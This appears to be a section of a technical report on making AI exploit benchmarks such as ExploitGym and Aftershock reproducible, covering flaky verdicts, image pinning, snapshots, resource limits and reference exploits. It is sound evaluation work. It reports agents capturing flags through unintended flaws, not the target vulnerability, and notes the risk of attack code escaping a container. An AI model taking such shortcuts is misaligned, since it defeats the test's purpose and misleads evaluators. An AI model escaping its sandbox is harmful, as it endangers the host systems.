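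Exploit benchmarks don't need numbers like these for most purposes. Exploits fail much more often than these tests do, so you can learn far more about them from ten runs. Rare faults in the environment also have little effect on a score. If a fault spoils 0.1% of trials, a benchmark with 900 tasks would have about one wrong verdict on average. Such faults matter more when a checker accepts an exploit that succeeds even once in thousands of tries.

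The Qiskit results also cast doubt on the independence assumption. Release 0.45.1 had 21 flaky tests, 0.45.2 had none, and 0.45.3 had 18. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because a test that fails on 0.1% of runs has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 independent runs in a row. The code may have changed and changed back, or conditions on the computing cluster may have differed between batches. Kim and colleagues warn that shared machine state, processor speed and competing jobs can make failures occur together, so that 10,000 runs contain less information than the formula assumes.

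Parallelism also affected the results. After Qiskit's developers told the team that its first set-up ran more in parallel than their own testing normally did, the team repeated the experiment with less parallelism and found less flakiness. Designers of exploit benchmarks face the same choice between running under stress to expose failures and running under normal conditions to measure how often they happen.

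### Reruns on a busy machine

Stressing the machine can save reruns if it makes failures more common. Shaker, a tool for finding flaky tests, runs tests while other programs compete for the processor and memory. In an earlier benchmark of Android applications, it found 95% of the known flaky tests, while the same number of ordinary reruns found 37.5%. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) took 137 Python tests that earlier research had found to be flaky and ran each up to 100 times with Shaker and up to 100 times without it.

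Shaker found a mix of passes and failures in 51 tests (37.2%), and ordinary reruns did so in 49 (35.8%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Each method found tests that the other missed, 13 for Shaker and 11 for ordinary reruns.

Stress helped expose some timing problems. One test, which sent two web requests and checked that a recorder had captured both, failed 51 times in 100 under stress and never without it. But stress made no clear difference to a test that depended on random numbers. Of the 31 tests whose failures had a known cause, 19 involved randomness and only three involved waiting for another task, so few had the kind of problem Shaker was designed to expose. The stress settings also came from the earlier work on Java and Android, and other settings might suit Python better.

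For exploits, these results suggest that testing on a busy machine is a useful second check for races but doesn't replace ordinary reruns. A benchmark should report success rates with and without artificial load separately, because a failure under load doesn't show how often the exploit fails in normal conditions.

Together, the two methods found flakiness in only 62 of the 137 tests known to be flaky (45.3%), and 61 of the others passed every time. Leal and colleagues conclude that reproducibility across different machines was the main limit and that more runs would reveal flakiness in few of the remaining tests. The first conclusion is plausible, particularly since they ran each test alone while the original study ran whole suites. The second is less certain, because a test that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass 200 in a row about 82% of the time, and more than half of the flaky Qiskit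 tests failed no more often than that.

An exploit that passed ten times on one machine may fail on another, just as a known flaky test may stop failing there. Anyone who reuses a set of "unreliable" exploits to evaluate a checker should first remeasure their reliability on the new machine. Otherwise the checker may appear to miss failures that never happened.

### Alternatives to more runs

Reruns take enough computing time in ordinary software development that researchers have tried to predict flakiness from a test's code. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) cite a report that the software company SAP uses 500 hours of computing time a day rerunning failures for one database product. They retested prediction methods with excellent published results. On a dataset with more carefully checked labels, and with different projects for training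 and testing, their versions of two detectors did no better than a program that always predicts the more common label.

The models still identified nearly all the flaky tests in another dataset, which contained only types of flakiness that people can usually recognise from code. Some causes are therefore visible without running the test. But when the team examined 86 flaky tests of complete applications, the code and the log together revealed a cause for only 42%. Diagnosing the rest required more evidence from running them. Exploits probably pose a similar problem, because an exploit's code doesn't show the state of the heap or the load on the machine.

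Reruns are an imperfect reference too, because they can miss flaky tests. Gültekin and colleagues note that an earlier project missed some even after running whole test suites 10,000 times. Kim and colleagues report that, in that project, 10 runs would have found only about 26% of the flaky tests, 100 runs about 45%, and 1,000 runs about 67%. Labels such as "stable" and "reliable" should therefore include the number of runs behind them.

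When someone already knows the cause of a failure, a controlled change can replace hundreds of reruns. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,115 flaky tests with scripts that reproduce their failures. One test saves the same data twice and compares the files, which include a time recorded to the nearest second. It fails only if that time changes between the two saves, so adding a two-second delay between them makes it fail every time.

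The team also adds the delay to the corrected test, which still passes. This supports the explanation that the original test depended on timing and that the correction removed the dependence. A benchmark could confirm the cause of an unreliable verdict the same way, for example by delaying a database that sometimes starts late. The benchmark would still need ordinary reruns to measure how often the database starts late without the added delay.

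## Pinning, snapshots and resets

Rerunning an exploit shows how unstable its verdict is but does not remove the cause. Evaluators can remove some causes by controlling the environment, starting with the target's files, then the machine and the network.

### Archiving images and pinning versions

The first step is to keep the built image and refer to it by the hash that Docker computes from its contents. Unlike a tag, the hash changes whenever the files do, so two teams that use the same hash have the same image. This removes the drift that comes from rebuilding, but not chance events inside the target, differences between hosts, or changes in anything the program downloads after it starts.

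Pinning an image by its hash doesn't preserve the image. Malka and colleagues found that more than half of the old images they looked for were gone. Maintainers of a benchmark that has to last should keep copies of its images on at least two servers. Images built on the same base can share its layers, so the copies can take less space than the number of tasks suggests.

Pinning packages and compilers matters when someone has to rebuild an image, for example to turn on a defence. If the package server no longer has the pinned version, the build stops with an error instead of installing another version.

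Pinning in a Dockerfile doesn't guarantee reproducible builds by itself. In the statistical analysis by Malka and colleagues, some pinning rules were associated with slightly worse reproducibility, though the effects were below 3% and other differences between the projects may explain them. They still recommend pinning, but for stronger guarantees they point to functional package managers such as Nix and Guix, which build each package from an exact list of inputs, including the compiler, and can produce images that Docker runs.

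For K-REPRO, their system for reproducing Linux kernel bugs, Pu and colleagues compiled every kernel with the GCC 10 compiler and syzbot's kernel configuration, which turns on a sanitizer. This standard build removes compiler differences between tasks, but it also excludes some tasks. They dropped 16 of the 116 available kernelCTF bugs because the fix wasn't in the main Linux source code or the vulnerable kernel wouldn't start in their virtual machine. Pinning also preserves wrong settings, so the three failures they traced to a mismatched environment would recur on every run.

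The agent's tools can drift even if the target stays the same. In ExploitGym, agents can install packages from Ubuntu's servers and from PyPI, the main server for Python packages, while they work. An agent tested in June may therefore have newer tools than one tested in January. Having agents install from a local copy of those servers, frozen on a stated date, would prevent this.

### Recording the kernel and processor

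A container image can't pin the host's kernel or processor, so the evaluator should record both. This record helps to distinguish drift from chance when a verdict changes. A virtual machine pins the target's kernel and can often present the same processor features on different hosts, although the hosts may still run at different speeds.

Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym on cloud machines with 96 virtual processors, cloud machines with 288, and machines with two 96-core AMD processors. They don't report which agents or tasks ran on each kind. If one agent had run mostly on the slowest kind, the effect of the machine would look like a difference in ability. Assigning tasks to machines at random would prevent this bias, and recording which machine produced each verdict would let readers check for it.

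### Fresh instances and snapshots

The next step is to start every trial from a known state, so that earlier trials can't affect it. K-REPRO, ExploitGym and *Aftershock* each do this differently.

K-REPRO's snapshots give the virtual machine identical memory at every start, which Pu and colleagues say reduces nondeterminism between runs. But after the machine resumes, the host may schedule it differently and network messages may arrive at different times, so two trials soon diverge. Snapshots therefore help more with memory layout than with races.

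In ExploitGym, the agent decides when to reset the target. If it makes five attempts without a reset, the first four may have changed the target in a way that helps the fifth. The captured flag would still show that the agent broke in, but the final exploit might fail on a clean target. Replaying the exploit on a fresh instance would show whether it works there.

*Aftershock* separates development from verification. The agent works on its own virtual phone, where it has full privileges for debugging and the state persists throughout its work. When the agent submits an app, an ordinary program starts a second virtual phone, places a new secret in a protected file and launches the app there. The agent has no shell or network access to this second phone and can't read its logs. It receives only the verdict and a brief reason for any failure.

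This arrangement removes any dependence on the development phone, a common problem because many unfinished exploits still needed debugging help available only there. In one case, a program worked when the agent launched it from a debugging shell but not when it ran as an app, because the app started with a different heap layout. The checker also archives every app that passes, along with its hash, so someone can later rerun exactly the same exploit.

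The second phone boots from scratch for each trial, so the kernel's address and initial heap can vary. *Aftershock* therefore keeps some of the randomness that K-REPRO removes. Its trials are better evidence of how an exploit would perform on a phone it has never run on, while K-REPRO's snapshots give an agent more consistent feedback during development.

Resets are much harder on physical devices. Someone has to reinstall a phone's software by hand and recover the phone if something goes wrong, so *Aftershock* tried only nine of its 17 exploits on real phones.

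### Processor and memory limits

Fixed limits on processor time and memory make trials on different machines more comparable and stop one agent from using up a shared machine's resources. ExploitGym limits each agent's container to 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. The exploit's final run is on a separate target, so the target's limits matter too, especially for exploits that rely on race conditions.

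A limit doesn't reserve anything, so the evaluator also has to control how many trials run at once.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much such limits matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The model, agent software and tasks stayed the same across six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the recommended resources and killed it as soon as it exceeded them. The table shows three of the six settings.

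| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented accidental failures, and most of the tasks spared such a failure would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents could use more resource-intensive methods, such as installing large packages, so the benchmark became easier. Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount and a higher hard limit for each task, with a gap wide enough to absorb brief spikes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels agree within the noise.

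Those figures come from coding tasks, with new agent runs for each setting, so they don't measure how often a limit changes the verdict on a fixed exploit. Running out of memory can also look like a crash caused by the exploit, so the checker should read why the target stopped and record an environment error if memory ran out, unless the attack is meant to exhaust it.

### Local copies of outside services

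The last measure is to replace outside services with local copies. The bookshop website from the earlier example could contact a small program that imitates the payment company. Outages, rate limits and unannounced changes at the real company would then not affect verification. The copy still has to start on time, and it may leave out behaviour that the vulnerability depends on.

ExploitGym and *Aftershock* both block most internet access, mainly so that agents can't look up published exploits. The same restriction keeps many outside services from affecting a trial.

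Most evaluators can't make a local copy of a hosted AI model. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but it hasn't measured the effect formally. Spreading agent runs over several days would average out some of this variation. Reruns of saved exploits avoid it because they don't use the model.

Keeping these conditions the same also makes comparisons within a benchmark easier to interpret. *AgentXploit* uses the same code, interface, time limit and external checker whether agents have to find a vulnerability or receive a description of it, so a difference in scores should mostly reflect the information the agents had.

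### How much flakiness do these measures remove?

Nobody has isolated the effect of the measures used in K-REPRO, ExploitGym or *Aftershock*. Pu and colleagues used snapshots in both of their main runs, and every *Aftershock* trial started from a clean instance, so neither study shows how much verdicts would have varied without snapshots or clean instances.

A direct test would rerun saved exploits with one measure turned on and then off. Running 20 exploits ten times under each condition would take 400 executions and no model calls. Ideally, the 20 would include several race exploits and several that depend on memory layout, since a snapshot probably affects the two groups differently.

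### Testing the environment with a reference exploit

Pinning and resets address only the causes of nondeterminism and drift that someone has anticipated. Evaluators can find others by running a reference exploit, one known to work, on each task before and after the evaluation, under the same conditions as the agents' submissions.

If the exploit fails before the agents run, the evaluator can repair or exclude the task before paying for those runs. If it works before the runs but fails afterwards, something may have changed in between, and an agent's failure on that task is hard to interpret. The evaluator should then remove the task from the scores of all the agents being compared.

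When the reference exploit fails on a task, the agent's result has to be voided whether it was a pass or a failure. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the reference exploit fails on 20, including 5 that the agent solved. Voiding all 20 gives a score of 35 out of 80, or 44%. Voiding only the agent's 15 failures gives 40 out of 85, or 47%, because the score still includes passes that were due to good luck after the unlucky failures are removed.

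The reference exploit can be flaky. Terminal-Bench treats fixes for unstable reference solutions as routine updates, and exploits have more reasons to be unstable than ordinary programs. Running the exploit only once before and once after the evaluation would void many sound tasks. Running it several times at each point, and requiring at least one pass in each batch, makes this less likely. The table assumes that the runs are independent and the environment hasn't changed.

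| Reliability of the reference exploit | Sound task voided, 1 run before and after | 5 runs before and after | 10 runs before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 91% | 31% | 6% |

Requiring only one pass will detect a task that no longer works at all, but not one that has become much harder. If drift lowers the exploit's reliability from 90% to 30%, ten runs will still include at least one pass 97% of the time. A better check measures the exploit's usual reliability when the task is added and compares later results with it. For an exploit that normally works 90% of the time, requiring at least seven passes in ten would accept a sound environment about 99% of the time and reject the degraded one about as often.

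Many tasks have no reference exploit, because writing one can take an expert a long time and public bug reports often include only a PoC. *Aftershock* reproduced 38 bugs on Android, only ten of which had a published exploit that gained extra privileges. Wang and colleagues say that ExploitGym lacks known exploits for some tasks because exploitation is difficult, and that some of its vulnerabilities may not be exploitable. One advantage they see in lacking known exploits is that a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has published. Benchmark developers can write their own reference exploits without losing this advantage if they keep them private.

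A reference PoC is a useful but weaker substitute. It can show that the vulnerable code is still present and reachable, but not that an attacker can get any further. It may also have no visible effect on a build without a sanitizer. For ExploitGym vulnerabilities that came without a PoC, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6, write one and then checked it by hand.

Exploits saved from earlier evaluations could serve as references for the 239 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (27%) that at least one agent solved across all its experiments. These exploits would first need reruns to measure their reliability, and they would cover mostly the easier tasks. The other 659 tasks would still have only a PoC.

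### When a stable target is too easy

A highly repeatable environment can make an unreliable exploit look reliable. Suppose an exploit works with only one in 16 memory layouts, and the agent develops it on a virtual machine that always resumes from the same snapshot, and so always has the same layout. The agent can adjust the exploit until it works with that layout. The exploit then passes every rerun from the snapshot, but it would work on only about 6% of newly booted machines.

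The error always favours the agent, because the agent keeps whatever works on the layout in front of it.

One solution is to boot the target ten times and save a snapshot after each boot. The agent develops its exploit on one snapshot, and the checker tests it on the other nine. An exploit that works with one layout in 16 would have about a 90% chance of passing on at most one of the nine. Evaluations would still be repeatable because they would all use the same ten snapshots. This takes more storage, and agents must not have access to the nine test snapshots.

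Turning off ASLR creates a similar problem, because it removes a defence as well as a source of random failures. An exploit that relies on a fixed address can then pass every time, even though it would almost never work on a normal system. That may be acceptable if the benchmark measures whether an agent understands a vulnerability, but not if it measures the threat to real users.

### ExploitGym with its defences on

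After ExploitGym's main experiments, Wang and colleagues turned on the standard defences and had the agents retry the tasks they had solved. The table shows how many tasks each of the three strongest models solved before and after the change.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
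| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models had 38 successes combined with the defences off and none with them on. The setting also affects comparisons between the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with the defences off and about 2.1 times as many with them on.

These drops don't measure flakiness, because the agents started the tasks over, and some successes would have disappeared even with the defences off. When Pu and colleagues repeated their kernel experiment, the agent again reproduced 80% of the bugs it had reproduced the first time. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have kept about 126 of its 157 successes, but it kept only 45. The defences therefore probably explain most of the drop, though the two experiments involve different models and tasks.

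Other evidence shows that agents' scores vary even when the target stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. In a separate ExploitGym experiment that gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it had succeeded on 127 tasks by the two-hour mark, compared with 157 in the main two-hour experiment. The longer limit may have changed how the agent used its time, but a gap of 30 tasks is large.

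Several defences also changed at once. For ordinary programs, the team turned on ASLR and stack canaries, which are secret values that reveal when a program has overwritten certain memory. For V8, it turned on ASLR and a sandbox that limits what an attacker can do with corrupted memory. For the kernel, it turned on address randomisation and restricted a feature that gives ordinary users access to more of the kernel's code. The sandbox and the kernel restrictions block attacks without relying on chance, so a measurement of all the defences together, however precise, wouldn't show how much randomness ASLR adds.

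To measure that randomness, the team could take the exploits that succeeded with the defences on and run each many times, with new addresses each time. Repeating the runs with only ASLR turned off would show how many of the failures came from ASLR. The exploits from the main experiment would be less useful, because any that rely on a fixed address would fail almost every time with ASLR on. Those failures would reflect a missing capability rather than an unstable verdict.

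The best approach is to report scores both with and without defences, as Wang and colleagues do. Scores without defences can separate weaker agents that would otherwise all score zero, and scores with defences are closer to the threat that real systems face.

### Pinning and security updates

Pinning also prevents security fixes from reaching the software. Malka and colleagues found that some authors in the Docker literature recommend pinning the exact image, while others prefer a tag that continues to receive updates.

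A vulnerability benchmark's target should stay exploitable, but only through the intended flaw. The pinned image also contains many other programs and libraries in which researchers keep finding flaws. Newer models may learn about these flaws in training and use them as shortcuts, so a task can become easier even though none of its files have changed. Agents already capture flags by other routes. In ExploitGym, 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags didn't count because the agent hadn't used the intended vulnerability. Most such cases involved a different flaw near the intended one, and Wang and colleagues note that agents may also know about flaws in older versions.

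Attack code could escape from a container through an unpatched flaw in the kernel of the host, the machine that runs the benchmark. Keeping an old host kernel for repeatability isn't worth that risk. It is safer to run an old target kernel inside a virtual machine, patch the host regularly, and record the host's version with each result.

Updating the software around a vulnerability can break the reference exploit, but repairing it may be cheap. *Aftershock* reports that an agent successfully adapted all 17 exploits to the newest kernel that was still vulnerable on the same Android branch, at a median cost of $11.59 in model fees. Moving them to a neighbouring branch also worked every time, at a median of $32.51. Most same-branch repairs were small, such as changing a hard-coded address. These costs apply only when a working exploit already exists.

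A sensible compromise is to pin everything and update the pins at planned times, releasing a new benchmark version with each update. Under Terminal-Bench's versioning scheme, users should rerun the agents when the first number changes and regrade the saved work when the second changes, but can keep their results when only the third changes. Its maintainers treat pinning a changing dependency as a third-number change. That is too lenient for an exploit benchmark, where a different library version should at least require rerunning the saved exploits.

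### What to disclose

A report on an exploit benchmark should state:

- the benchmark version, the hash of each image, and any software that agents could download during the evaluation
- the target's kernel, the host's kernel and processor, and how many trials ran on each machine at once
- the time limits, and the guaranteed and maximum processor and memory allowances for both the agent and the target
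- whether each trial began with a new boot or a snapshot, and whether the agent had developed its exploit on the same snapshot
- which defences were on, and any secret information the agent received, such as a randomised address
- the number of agent runs per task, the number of reruns per exploit, and the rule for combining verdicts
- which tasks had a reference exploit, how often it passed before and after the evaluation, and which tasks the evaluators voided
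- the number of infrastructure errors and how they affected the score
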